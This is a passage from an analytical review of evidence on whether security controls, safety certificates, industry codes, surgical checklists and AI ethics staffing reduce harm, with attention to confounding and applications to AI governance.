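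Questionnaire answers also become less informative as companies learn what insurers want. Between Marsh's 2023 and 2025 studies, the share of companies with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). Setting a target takes little effort, so in the newer study Marsh asked more about how thoroughly companies used their tools.

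The review also includes a little evidence on governance, from IBM's 2023 comparison of 26 factors with the cost of a data breach. Building security into software development was associated with the largest reduction in cost, followed by employee training and then by having and testing a response plan. Having a response team ranked fifth, board-level oversight 16th and appointing a chief information security officer 18th. All six were associated with lower costs, but the most visible structures ranked well down the list. This ranking is as open to confounding as Marsh's.

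### Why multi-factor authentication ranks last

Multi-factor authentication asks users for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A study of Microsoft accounts, cited in Woods and Seymour's review, found that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. Google's version, which uses a prompt on the owner's device, stopped 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks. Yet multi-factor authentication had the lowest ratio of the 11 controls in Marsh's 2023 data.

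Much of the discrepancy arises because Microsoft counted accounts, while Marsh counted companies, which have many accounts and many other ways in. A control that blocks nearly all attacks on the accounts it covers can therefore reduce a company's incidents by much less. If stolen logins cause 40% of a company's incidents, blocking 99% of those would reduce all incidents by about 40%, for a ratio of 1.66. If half the attackers find an account or an old system that doesn't require a second proof of identity, incidents fall by only 20% and the ratio is 1.25.

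Marsh's results for separate questions only partly fit this explanation. The ratio was 1.25 for requiring multi-factor authentication for all remote logins, 0.85 for requiring it for administrators, and 0.84 for requiring it for the most sensitive data. Companies that did all three had a ratio of 1.44, which Marsh McLennan takes as evidence that partial coverage doesn't work. Woods and Seymour also suggest that large companies face more skilled attackers, who can get around the control by hijacking an employee's phone number.

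But a useless control should have a ratio of 1, and this one had a ratio of 0.85. Taken literally, that means companies that required a second proof of identity from administrators had about 18% more incidents than those that didn't. It's hard to see how the requirement could have caused that. More likely, the companies that adopted it were larger or more often attacked, or the result was chance. So Marsh's method can show an 18% gap that the control didn't cause.

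The same problem appears in another data set, on ransom payments. Among ransomware victims, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not help restore locked files. Woods and Seymour's explanation is that companies with the control have more mature security in general, and so are better at recovering.

The 99% figure also has a weakness, because technology companies are unlikely to publish studies in which their products fail. Still, the mechanism is simple, and a second company found similar results. A company should use multi-factor authentication everywhere it can, but should not expect it to make up for an unpatched server.

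### Tabletop exercises and a 13% gap

Marsh's 2023 study left out incident-response planning because the analysts kept only controls they expected to affect how often incidents happen. The 2025 update included it. *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (Marsh McLennan, 2025) reports that organizations that regularly hold tabletop exercises and breach drills are 13% less likely to have a material cyber event.

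That is surprising, because a drill rehearses what to do after attackers get in. Marsh's explanation is that planning also leads to better habits and stronger controls. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), running exercises often leads to investment in other parts of a security program. Well-drilled staff may also contain an intrusion before it becomes "material".

The gap could also appear if drills did nothing. Suppose well-run companies have a 2% chance of an incident each year and other companies have a 4% chance, whether or not they drill. Well-run companies are somewhat more likely to hold drills, so they make up 60% of the companies that drill and 40% of those that don't.

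| | Companies that drill | Companies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are well run (2% incident rate) | 60% | 40% |
| Share that are not (4% incident rate) | 40% | 60% |
| Overall incident rate | 2.8% | 3.2% |

The rate for companies that drill is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.8%, and the same calculation for the others gives 3.2%. Companies that drill therefore have 12.5% fewer incidents, almost exactly Marsh's figure, even though no drill prevented an incident. The two groups don't have to be extremely different to produce this result.

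Confounding can also hide a benefit. Banks invest heavily in security and still suffer many attacks, because criminals target them. If the companies that drill were mostly frequent targets like banks, with the 60% and 40% in the table reversed, drills would have to cut each company's risk by about 24% to produce a 13% gap. The same gap is therefore compatible with drills that do nothing and with drills that cut risk by about 24%.

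Marsh's results may also partly reflect chance. By the formula for firm-years, with an incident rate of 10%, a study would need about 7,900 companies in each group to detect a 13% difference reliably. Marsh analyzed "thousands" of organizations, and its press release gives no margin of error. The ranking of controls also differs between two versions of the release. The Business Wire version, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, puts response planning fourth and does not list hardening above it, while the version on Marsh's own site puts hardening first and response planning fifth.

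In its press release, Marsh calls response planning an "effective control in decreasing" the probability of a claim. The report itself was more careful, at least in the passages Insurance Portal quoted, where companies with proactive training and regular patching "appeared to be better positioned". Marsh also sells tabletop exercises, and in marketing its cyber services it cites a 2023 IBM figure that creating and testing response plans reduces losses by $1.49 million on average. IBM at least measured the cost of each breach, which is what a response plan ought to affect, but its comparison has the same confounding.

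Fraud claims give one reason to think drills could reduce losses. At-Bay's customers who reported a fraudulent payment within three days recovered at least some of the money 70% of the time, compared with 27% for those who took more than 30 days, according to its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026). Some of that gap may reflect simpler frauds that victims notice sooner, but speed also matters because a bank can't freeze money that has already left. If a drill teaches the finance team to call the bank and the insurer at once, it might well save money.

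Insurers are well placed to test whether tabletop exercises reduce claims. They already include free security services with many policies, so one of them could offer an exercise to a random half of its customers and compare the two groups' claims. At-Bay's figures imply about 6.5 claims per 100 customers a year. At that rate, detecting a 13% reduction would take around 12,500 customers in each group, and At-Bay covers close to 40,000 businesses. But if only a third of the companies accepted the offer, the trial would have to be more than nine times as large.

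### Training looks better in claims data than in experiments

Similar trials have in effect already been done for awareness training, and the results don't match the claims data. Marsh's 2023 ratio of 1.76 implies that companies with annual phishing campaigns had 43% fewer incidents. In 2025 awareness training and phishing tests ranked just above response planning. But in the two randomized phishing trials, training barely reduced clicks at one organization and increased them at the other.

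These studies measured different things, and a program might help in ways that click rates don't reflect, for example by teaching staff where to report a suspicious payment request. Help Net Security also reports that in Marsh's data, realistic and up-to-date training mattered more than frequent training, so the programs in the experiments may not have been the best available. Even so, a 43% drop in all incidents is hard to believe when the direct effect on clicking is so small. In 2023, 89% of companies ran phishing campaigns. The other 11% had skipped a cheap measure that nearly every insurer asks about, and they had probably skipped less visible measures as well.

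The experiments deserve more weight on whether training reduces incidents, because a lottery decided who got the training. The 13% figure for drills also calls for caution, because it comes from the same questionnaires and is a much smaller difference.

### VPN appliances

Security products can also add risk. A virtual private network (VPN) lets employees reach a company's internal systems from elsewhere, and many companies run one on their own internet-facing appliance. At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) reports that these companies were nearly four times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as companies with a cloud-based VPN or none. For users of certain Cisco and Citrix products, the risk was nearly seven times that of companies where At-Bay detected no VPN. TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools* gives 5.8 times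 for SonicWall and 5.5 for Palo Alto.

Coalition, a second insurer, similarly found that its customers with one type of Cisco appliance had five times the claim rate of their peers, according to Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Security Controls*.

These ratios have several other possible explanations. An old appliance may be a sign of neglect elsewhere. At-Bay itself argues that a company with one visible weakness probably has more inside its network, and that criminals use old VPNs to pick victims for this reason. Industry also matters. Manufacturers were 60% more likely than the average customer to run a VPN that At-Bay considered risky, and they also face less security regulation than hospitals or banks. A company where At-Bay detected no VPN may be small, or may have few systems worth reaching from outside.

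Something other than the product may be at fault. According to Techzine, At-Bay's security chief, Adam Tyra, blamed the growing complexity of Cisco's and Citrix's products more than the products themselves. Companies install them correctly and then miss patches. Coalition found that attackers used stolen logins in 40 to 60% of the ransomware cases that began at a VPN or firewall, so in those cases multi-factor authentication might have helped more than a new appliance. At-Bay says it adjusted for how common each product is. This stops a popular product from looking dangerous just because many companies own it, but it doesn't account for other differences between the companies that own each product.

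The events of 2025 make a stronger case that the appliance itself matters. From July, the criminal group Akira concentrated on companies with SonicWall devices, which were present in 86% of its attacks on At-Bay's customers that year. At-Bay reports that Akira attacks rose by 364% in the second half of the year and pushed up ransomware overall by 53%. The change came from attackers having a method that worked on one kind of device, not from SonicWall's customers suddenly becoming worse managed. Many attackers struck within hours or even minutes of getting in. A company that had already retired its appliance would have escaped that method, even if it was careless in other ways.

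At-Bay's most quoted figures are weaker evidence about the risk of VPNs than they appear. VPNs were the way in for 38% of ransomware claims with a known entry point in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. These shares don't show how risky a VPN is, because they could be high simply because VPNs are common. The VPN share would also rise if attackers gave up on other routes, as some did with email, which led to 6% of direct ransomware claims in 2024 and none in 2025.

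### Security software and paid monitoring

The same confusion affects a claim about security software. At-Bay (2026) reported that 60% of Akira's victims had a leading endpoint detection product, which watches laptops and servers for signs of attack, and concluded that having such a product isn't enough. That is true, since criminals still attacked those victims, but the 60% figure can't show whether the product reduced risk unless we also know what share of all At-Bay's customers had it. If 80% had it, customers with the product were over 60% less likely to become victims than those without. If 60% had it, the two groups were equally likely to become victims.

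At-Bay recommends managed detection and response, a service in which outside specialists monitor a company's systems around the clock. Every company that Akira attacked but failed to encrypt had such a service, and none of the customers using At-Bay's own service filed an Akira claim in 2025. Constant monitoring makes sense because two-thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or on weekends, when a company's own staff were probably not working. In one case, an attacker with stolen VPN credentials began probing 126 machines at 2:10 a.m., and At-Bay's team stopped the attack within 15 minutes.

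The figures are weaker evidence, and At-Bay sells the monitoring service. It doesn't say how many monitored customers it had, or how many companies using another provider's monitoring still had their data encrypted by attackers. If Akira struck one customer in 250 that year, a group of 250 monitored customers would have had a 37% chance of no Akira attacks even if monitoring were useless. At-Bay also advertises a 99.999% "incident avoidance rate" without defining an incident, and about 94% of its customers already go a given year without a claim.

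Companies may be able to get much of the benefit without buying anything. Tyra said in Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* that an effective detection tool gives almost the same protection if the company lets it block attacks automatically and watches its alerts. Many companies leave the blocking switched off. Tyra's advice is more persuasive because At-Bay earns nothing from it. Marsh McLennan's data also support it. They show that a breach was about 10% less likely for each additional 25% of computers that a company covered with detection software. A purchase order wouldn't show how many of its computers a company had covered.

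### Who produces the evidence

Nearly everyone who publishes claims data has something to sell. At-Bay and Coalition sell insurance and security services, Marsh sells advice and exercises, and Woods and Seymour both have positions at Coalition. But insurers have a stronger incentive than ordinary vendors to reduce the whole loss, because they pay the claim, while a vendor at most guarantees its own product (Pain and Romanosky, 2026). A broker like Marsh is less exposed to losses because it arranges the policy but doesn't pay the claims.

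The two interventions at the top of the review, reducing attack surface and patching, are routine maintenance that a company's own technicians can do with free guidance. Commercial bias would probably have favored products, and Woods and Seymour say that the result surprised them and increased their confidence. That reason for confidence applies more to the findings on attack surface and patching than to anything At-Bay or Marsh reports about services they offer.

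The review has another bias that is harder to correct. Researchers study what they can measure, and scans make internet-facing systems easy to measure. Few studies covered internal controls such as administrator rights, and those that did relied on questionnaires. A control may therefore rank low or be missing because researchers couldn't observe it. Legibility distorts this research much as it distorts companies' spending. The bias may matter less than it seems, because attackers outside the company see the same systems that scans cover.

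Even with all these data, insurers can't predict claims very well. Pain and Romanosky report that insurers still struggle to distinguish companies precisely by their cyber risk, so premiums often give companies with weak security little reason to improve. For some time, companies probably won't be able to use lower premiums as confirmation that their AI programs work.

The lesson about attack surface applies to AI better than most of the others. An AI agent's attack surface includes every tool, password and database it can use, so cutting the agent's permissions shrinks that surface. The lesson about patching applies less well. A software maker can usually fix a flaw and check the fix, but a developer who retrains a model to refuse one harmful request may find that a slightly different wording still works. Like the field experiments, claims data can't show how to prevent a rare catastrophe.

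Insurers could start collecting better evidence about ordinary corporate users of AI with the next renewal form. They could ask how many of a company's AI agents can move money without a person's approval, and how long the company took to shut an agent down the last time it tried. Asking whether the company has an AI policy or has bought an AI governance platform would repeat the mistake insurers made with backups.

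## Long-run studies of committees, certificates, industry codes and checklists

Marsh's figure for tabletop exercises compares companies that drill with companies that don't, so good management could explain the difference. Researchers can remove part of this problem by following the same organizations for years before and after they adopt a measure. If a company was well run throughout, good management can't explain why its record improved in the year it set up a committee.

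Suppose one group of factories earns a safety certificate and a second group doesn't.

| | Injuries in the year before | Injuries in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that earn the certificate | 800 | 576 |
| Factories that don't | 1,000 | 900 |

The certificate prevented 144 injuries, or 20% of the 720 that the certified factories would have had if their injuries had fallen by 10%, as they did where there were no certificates. A customer who looks only at the second year sees 36% fewer injuries at the certified factories, which overstates the effect because those factories were safer to begin with. A manager who compares them with their own past sees a 28% fall, but some of that would have happened without the certificate.

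This calculation removes differences between the groups only if they stay constant. If a new chief executive buys the certificate and replaces the most dangerous machines in the same year, the calculation attributes the effects of both to the certificate. A factory that seeks a certificate after an unusually bad year would also tend to improve without one. And the method uses only evidence from organizations that change, so it is little help in evaluating a measure that nearly everyone adopted at once.

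### Committees that were followed by results

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) used this approach to test programs meant to bring more women and Black Americans into management. Large US employers must report the race and sex of their staff to the government every year. The researchers matched those reports to interviews about when each workplace had adopted each program. The data covered 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years per workplace.

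The table shows the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group, averaged over the years a program was in place. A dash means the change could easily be due to chance.

| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity training for managers | – | −7% | – |
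| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |

The top three programs make somebody responsible for progress. The bottom two try to change how individual managers think, and they had no effect overall. At least for white women, training worked better in workplaces where somebody was also responsible for progress.

Some of these percentages describe very small numbers of people. Committees raised Black women's average share of management jobs from 1.4% to 1.8%, and white women's from 23.0% to 26.2%. In a workplace with 87 managers, roughly what the sample's averages imply, that is about a third of one manager for Black women and about three managers for white women.

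Kalev and colleagues worried that some other event, such as a looming lawsuit, might have led employers both to set up a committee and to promote more women. If so, the workforce should often have begun to change before the committee existed. They looked two and three years before each adoption and mostly found no such change. The results also held when they compared only workplaces that adopted a given program at some point. Both checks could still have missed the effect of a new boss who arrived in the same year as the committee.

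This is the best evidence that some committees have a real effect. Workplaces with diversity committees changed more than workplaces without them, even though the researchers thought employers might adopt such programs for show, and employers did use them as a defense in court. Sociologists who write about decoupling would expect a goal to lapse when no particular person or group is responsible for it. A diversity committee gave that responsibility to people from several departments, who looked for remedies and kept checking whether the numbers changed.

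Employers do not seem to have chosen programs by their results. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces trained their managers in diversity, but only 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff. Outside pressure also mattered when it was strong enough. All three groups made gains after discrimination lawsuits, but not when a workplace simply held a government contract, which brings affirmative action rules.

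Some experimental evidence on safety committees comes from Bangladesh, where the law required factories to set up committees of workers and managers. A coalition of US clothing companies enforced this rule at some of its suppliers, chosen at random in a trial with 84 garment factories. Boudreau reports in *Multinational enforcement of labour laws* that enforcement significantly improved compliance and led to a small but statistically significant improvement in indicators of factory safety. The law applied to the comparison factories too, so the trial measured the effect of a powerful customer checking that a committee exists and does its job.

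### A safety certificate that did two things

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace health and safety. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it required organizations to have certain processes but set no limit on harm, so a skeptic would expect it to produce paperwork rather than safer workplaces.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. The researchers then matched certified workplaces to similar uncertified ones and compared how the two groups changed. They estimate that certification itself cut injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer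 or restricted duties by 24%.

Both effects are useful to a customer choosing a supplier. The certificate identifies workplaces that were already safer, as a good signal should in Spence's model, and it seems to make them safer still. Only the second effect matters to a regulator thinking of requiring the certificate, because if every workplace must have one, it no longer identifies the safer ones.

 

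The exact figure of 20% is uncertain because a change of management could account for part of it. Employers also fill in the injury survey themselves, and certified workplaces may record injuries differently. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found that safety improved after certification at 211 US-listed manufacturers, with larger gains where operations were complex and had little slack. Sales growth and profitability also improved at these firms, perhaps because safer plants run better or because firms seek certification when the whole business is already improving.

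### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and in 1989 its main trade association created Responsible Care, a code of conduct that every member had to adopt. The code included more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

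The code specified what companies had to do but not what results they had to achieve. A member had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but chose its own target. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could in practice meet this requirement by using less office paper. Each member graded its own progress in a yearly report signed by its chief executive. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nobody outside had to check the reports, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

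King and Lenox (2000) used federal data on toxic emissions to follow 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct, which is consistent with some joining to deflect criticism. Members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

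The study gives only weak grounds for its second finding, that membership slowed the cleanup. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own past, the difference was no longer distinguishable from chance. That test relied on few companies, because most members had belonged from the start and only those that joined or left later could reveal an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which could make their cleanup look slower. The study does give decent grounds for saying that membership didn't speed up the cleanup.

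Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to deal with selection more directly. A company joins the program as a whole, so a plant can become a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the program costs Dow less, and its Louisiana plant may become a member as a result. The researchers used such reasons for joining as a rough substitute for random assignment. This works only if the cleanup in New Jersey doesn't also make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana.

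Program membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the program, based on data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel more than three years of progress. The earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most of its tests and increases of 7 to 9% in a few. The size of the increase depends a good deal on the data and method, but none of these analyses found that the program reduced pollution on average.

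### Fewer accidents at the same plants

The same two economists got a very different answer for serious accidents, which they defined as those that killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 of these accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

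That estimate depends on a large adjustment to the raw data, in which members did worse. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 non-member plants. Under their model, members would have had 4.31 without the program, which implies that member plants were inherently almost four times as dangerous as the others. They were probably more dangerous, given what King and Lenox found about who joined, but a difference that large is hard to accept without more evidence. The estimate was also statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold, and the effect on fatal accidents alone could be due to chance.

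A simpler method, which matches member plants to similar non-members, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, a fall of a little under 30% relative to the members' actual rate. Matching can't correct for unmeasured dangers, so it may understate the benefit. The program probably did prevent accidents, but anyone who quotes the 69% figure should also give the smaller one.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the two results by who benefits from each improvement and who pays for it. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its workers and raises its insurance costs. Managers can lower the risk partly by being more careful, and workers have a strong reason to help. Cutting toxic emissions often requires new equipment, and many of the pollutants were unregulated, so a company that spent the money got little back. The annual report that the chief executive had to sign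 may have been enough to improve safety but far too little to reduce pollution.

Measurement could also explain some of the gap. A company that starts keeping better records will report more emissions even if its actual emissions haven't changed, but it is very unlikely to find deaths it would otherwise have missed.

If the explanation from incentives is right, an AI company's voluntary code should work best against failures that hurt the company, such as the theft of a model that was expensive to train. It should do less to prevent harm to people outside the company, such as fraud by criminals using the model.

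### Adding outside certification

The obvious fix was to add outside checks. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported that the industry was answering King and Lenox's findings by pointing to a modernized management system and a security program with third-party verification. Third-party certification became mandatory for members in 2005.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants before and after a voluntary program introduced third-party certification, and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no discernible effect on accidents either.

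The result for emissions is more informative than the one for accidents, because every plant has emissions every year. Li and colleagues had 10,315 yearly observations of 1,136 facilities. If accidents were about as common as at member plants in the earlier study, a before-and-after comparison of two equal groups would need roughly 27,000 observations to reliably detect even a halving of the accident rate. Certification could therefore have prevented a fair number of accidents without a detectable effect in the data.

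The program clearly achieved one of its founders' aims by protecting members from the effects of one another's accidents, whether or not they polluted less. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others, and that this spillover shrank once the industry had its program. AI companies share a reputation in much the same way, which gives them a reason to publish common standards even if those standards have little effect.

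### Surgical checklists

In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues published a study of a 19-item checklist that surgical teams read aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The study covered 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after, at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

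Many governments and hospitals then adopted the checklist, and Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 Ontario hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could be due to chance. The data were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, a range that includes a useful benefit but rules out a halving.

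Lucian Leape, a surgeon who had long worked on patient safety, argued in an accompanying editorial that the checklist probably failed in Ontario because teams weren't really using it. Hospitals had reported nearly perfect compliance, but staff can easily tick every box on a form without doing the checks. Researchers who watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital found that staff completed every item before the first cut in none of them, although the hospital's records showed 100% compliance.

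The original study may instead have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, and hospital staff knew that researchers were watching. In its four hospitals in rich countries, the ones most like Ontario's, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. "They didn't really use it" is also a convenient defense, because people can say it about any measure that fails.

In a Norwegian trial, Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order, using departments still waiting as the comparison group. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist therefore seems able to prevent complications when a hospital introduces it with care, and Leape's explanation for Ontario looks more likely than not. It is less clear that the checklist saves as many lives as the first study suggested.

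Even so, Ontario's result is the better guide for a government considering a similar rule. The mandate produced a reported compliance rate, but patients were about as likely to die or have complications as before. A surgeon who intends to use the checklist properly can expect a result closer to Norway's.

### From these studies to an AI safety committee

Measures that organizations adopted voluntarily have a better record than those imposed on them. Workplaces that chose OHSAS 18001 had fewer injuries afterward. The certification that Responsible Care imposed on all its members had no visible effect, and the checklist did little when Ontario pressed every hospital to use it. Part of this pattern may be residual selection bias, because willing adopters tend to be improving anyway. Selection can't explain all of it, since the Norwegian departments were assigned their start dates by lot. Compulsion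 can still help, as the Bangladeshi factories improved a little when their customers enforced the law.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists features that effective industry programs share, including outside pressure, impartial checks on compliance and a way to revise the rules. The results since 2005 suggest that the checks have to examine the work itself.

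The diversity study is the closest match for an AI safety committee, and it supports making a named group responsible for a result. It doesn't show how much power the group needs, because Kalev and colleagues recorded only whether a workplace had a committee. Promoting more women also rarely required a company to give up revenue. A committee that wants to delay a profitable model faces much more resistance, and the diversity data don't show that it would succeed.

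The diversity committees could also track a number that the government collected every year. A committee overseeing the risk of an AI catastrophe has no such number, but one overseeing a company's AI agents could be responsible for how often the agents take unauthorized actions, and engineers outside the committee could do the counting. The company should also have someone sit in on a sample of its safety reviews, because its own records will probably show that staff completed every review, whether or not they did.

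## What staff report and do inside companies

A company's records can show that its staff completed a safety task without showing its purpose. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, interviewed 12 mid-level and senior workplace safety professionals monthly for six months about their current work. An embedded researcher also spent more than 240 hours observing in the field. The team then sorted the tasks into the four kinds of safety work in Rae and Provan's model.

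The professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work. They often couldn't state an objective for a task, and the researchers found no work aimed at reducing the risks workers faced. They had difficulty bringing about physical changes to the workplace because line managers' goals took priority over their advice.

Provan described the reasons in the Safety Labs by Slice interview *What Is the Role of a Safety Professional?* A safety professional can usually decide what training people need or how to classify an incident. Other people decide how to design a work site or how many staff to put on a shift, and those decisions affect safety far more. One senior professional told Provan that the most valuable part of the job was about 20 conversations a week, which passed information between departments and prevented problems. Others in the organization couldn't see those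 conversations, but they noticed when a report was a day late.

This resembles the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled, in which people neglect work that nobody can measure. But it is one person's view of their own job, and nobody tested whether the conversations prevented accidents. The whole study covers only 12 people and classifies their tasks by purpose, so it can't show that those tasks had no effect on injuries. A report written to satisfy an auditor might still prompt a manager to replace a dangerous machine.

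The findings apply best to AI staff who write policies, run reviews and answer questionnaires. They apply less to engineers who build content filters or restrict what an AI agent can access, which is physical safety work in Rae and Provan's sense.

### AI ethics staff from 2019 to 2023

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people who worked on ethics at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California. Most had ethics in their formal role. Nearly all said that outside pressure was a main reason such roles existed. The pressure came after scandals such as the one over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

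Several interviewees described ethics as a way to avoid losses. One said that it never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money". By then, some large companies were also disclosing AI's ethical problems to investors as risks. At nearly every meeting the researchers attended, ethics staff discussed how to add some measure of ethics to annual performance reviews, since their colleagues earned rewards for revenue, product launches and clicks.

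For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former AI ethics workers. Their coworkers were friendly and said they were happy to help, but problems arose when a recommendation took too long or might delay a launch. Ethics staff also found it hard to prove results in companies that relied on metrics, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they depended on. Because they had little formal authority, they had to persuade people, and they took a personal risk when they raised a problem. The risk was greatest for staff from marginalized backgrounds.

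The diversity committees that Kalev and colleagues studied were responsible for improving a number they could track. These ethics workers had the responsibility too, but they had little power to change a product and usually had no number to track.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The missing interviews could bias the results either way, since people with complaints may be more eager to talk, but those with the most serious complaints may be under the strictest agreements.

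### What had changed by 2025

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the best overview of later research. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the review, "responsible AI" includes fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. The review found that work which once depended on a few volunteers had become more formal, although many of the old obstacles remained.

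| Activity | Typical finding up to 2022 | Typical finding since 2023 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for unfair results | Individual advocates did it, or teams reacted to a public incident | More teams have regular procedures | Many staff don't understand the measures they use |
| Documentation | Often absent and rarely rewarded | Designated staff often write it | Standards vary and ownership is unclear |
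| Software toolkits | Few practitioners knew them | Teams use and adapt them | Most tools check a model's output and neglect earlier stages |
| Internal policies | Often missing or far from daily work | Checklists, audits and steering committees are spreading | Engineers struggle to turn policies into daily steps |

Some staff now have the performance measure that ethics workers wanted in 2019, but Deng and colleagues report that it rewards high-quality documentation. This probably produces better documents, but it could also draw effort away from fixing the problems they describe. Staff in several studies worried that documentation was turning into a compliance exercise.

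Some of the apparent progress may come from changes in whom researchers interviewed. As companies create jobs in responsible AI, researchers can find more people who know the subject, even if ordinary developers have learned nothing. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They perceived a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously, which is good evidence that attitudes changed, at least among those 26.

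Attitudes have changed more than resources. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies support responsible AI too little compared with building and releasing products. Teams are short of staff, and product schedules leave them little time for thorough evaluation. Because the figure counts papers, it doesn't show what share of companies neglect the work. The complaint appears in studies from both 2019 and 2025, so hiring specialists evidently hasn't ended it.

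More than 120 papers also report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training to do the work well. Without it, using a tool can do more harm than good. In a 2020 study that Deng and colleagues describe, data scientists overtrusted charts meant to explain a model. They didn't fully understand the charts and used them to explain away suspicious behavior. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant. They then tried to use the results to justify their model, and their companies could truthfully report that staff used a recognized toolkit.

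The review is least informative about the companies that build the most advanced models. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI that predict outcomes, such as whether someone will repay a loan. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where faster work and higher stakes may create different problems. Only nine of the papers included participants from Asia.

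### Motives, harm and two experiments

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants each, or roughly 2,900 interviews in total. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26, and some studies combined methods. Only two ran controlled experiments.

This literature describes responsible AI work in detail but rarely tests whether it works. If 20 employees say that a review process improved their product, they may be right, but they have no comparison group. To create one, a company could give a checklist to a random half of its product teams and, six months later, have independent testers count the faults in both groups' products.

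Deng and colleagues excluded papers that evaluate tools or algorithms without involving practitioners, so the count of two would leave out a technical test of a content filter, for example. The gap is in experiments on what companies and their staff do.

Interviews are much better evidence about motives. Ethics staff were well placed to know why their companies had created their jobs, and citing outside pressure does not flatter an employer. Later studies had similar findings. Practitioners often win support for their work by pointing to current or expected regulation, and in some companies work on explaining a model's decisions gained support only after customers asked for it. Companies may also set up policies and hire staff before a law takes effect.

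People can also be wrong about motives or have reasons to distort the truth. For example, staff who say their team needs more money would benefit from getting it. Their accounts are more credible when people in a different position report the same thing. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure includes auditors who had this happen only once, so the share of recommendations that companies ignored could be much lower.

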